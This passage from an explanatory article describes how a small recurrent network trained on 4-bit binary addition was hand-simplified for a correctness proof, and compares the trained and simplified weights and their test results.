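Anselmi trained the original network on all 256 sums of two 4-bit numbers. The training loss was zero whenever the network gave the right bit a probability between 90% and 98%, and it penalized higher confidence as well as lower, to keep the neurons away from extreme values. Anselmi then rounded the trained weights by hand to get the network in the proof:

| | Trained weights | Simplified weights |
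|---|---|---|
| From the two input bits to h₁ | 0.274, 0.275 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| From the two input bits to h₂ | −2.276, −2.279 | −2.25, −2.25 |
| From old h₁ and h₂ to h₁ | −0.402, −0.258 | −0.4, −0.25 |
| From old h₁ and h₂ to h₂ | 3.468, 2.187 | 3.5, 2.1875 |
| Biases | −0.679, 3.473 | −0.7, 3.5 |
| Y, rescaled to the same constant | 3.90h₁ + 1.04h₂ + 1 | 4h₁ + h₂ + 1 |

The two networks are similar but not equivalent. If both start from zero and read two 0s, Y is about −0.26 in the trained network and −0.42 in the simplified one. Both outputs are correctly 0, but the trained network is closer to a mistake. The trained network also passes two slightly different combinations of h₁ and h₂ to the next step, while the simplified one passes only Z. Anselmi chose the value 2.1875 to remove this difference, which made the proof easier. It took a few attempts to find a version that still worked.

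Anselmi proves that the simplified network would keep working after any sufficiently small change to its weights, but doesn't say how small, so the trained network may or may not be within that range. It could be outside the range even if its weights are similar to the simplified network's, since Anselmi reports that arbitrary manual changes usually break these networks.

The evidence that the trained network adds correctly is therefore experimental, though unusually thorough. The network correctly added every pair of numbers up to 14 bits long, about 268 million pairs. It also passed 100,000 random tests of 250 bits, 10,000 of 1,000 bits, and difficult cases up to a million bits long, such as long chains of carries. The simplified network passed the same tests, so the two gave identical outputs on all of them.

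The method could also apply to the trained weights directly. This would require replacing the two intervals with two-dimensional regions of h₁ and h₂ and checking that every transition lands inside the correct region. If the check succeeded, both networks would be error-free at every length, so their outputs would agree on every input.
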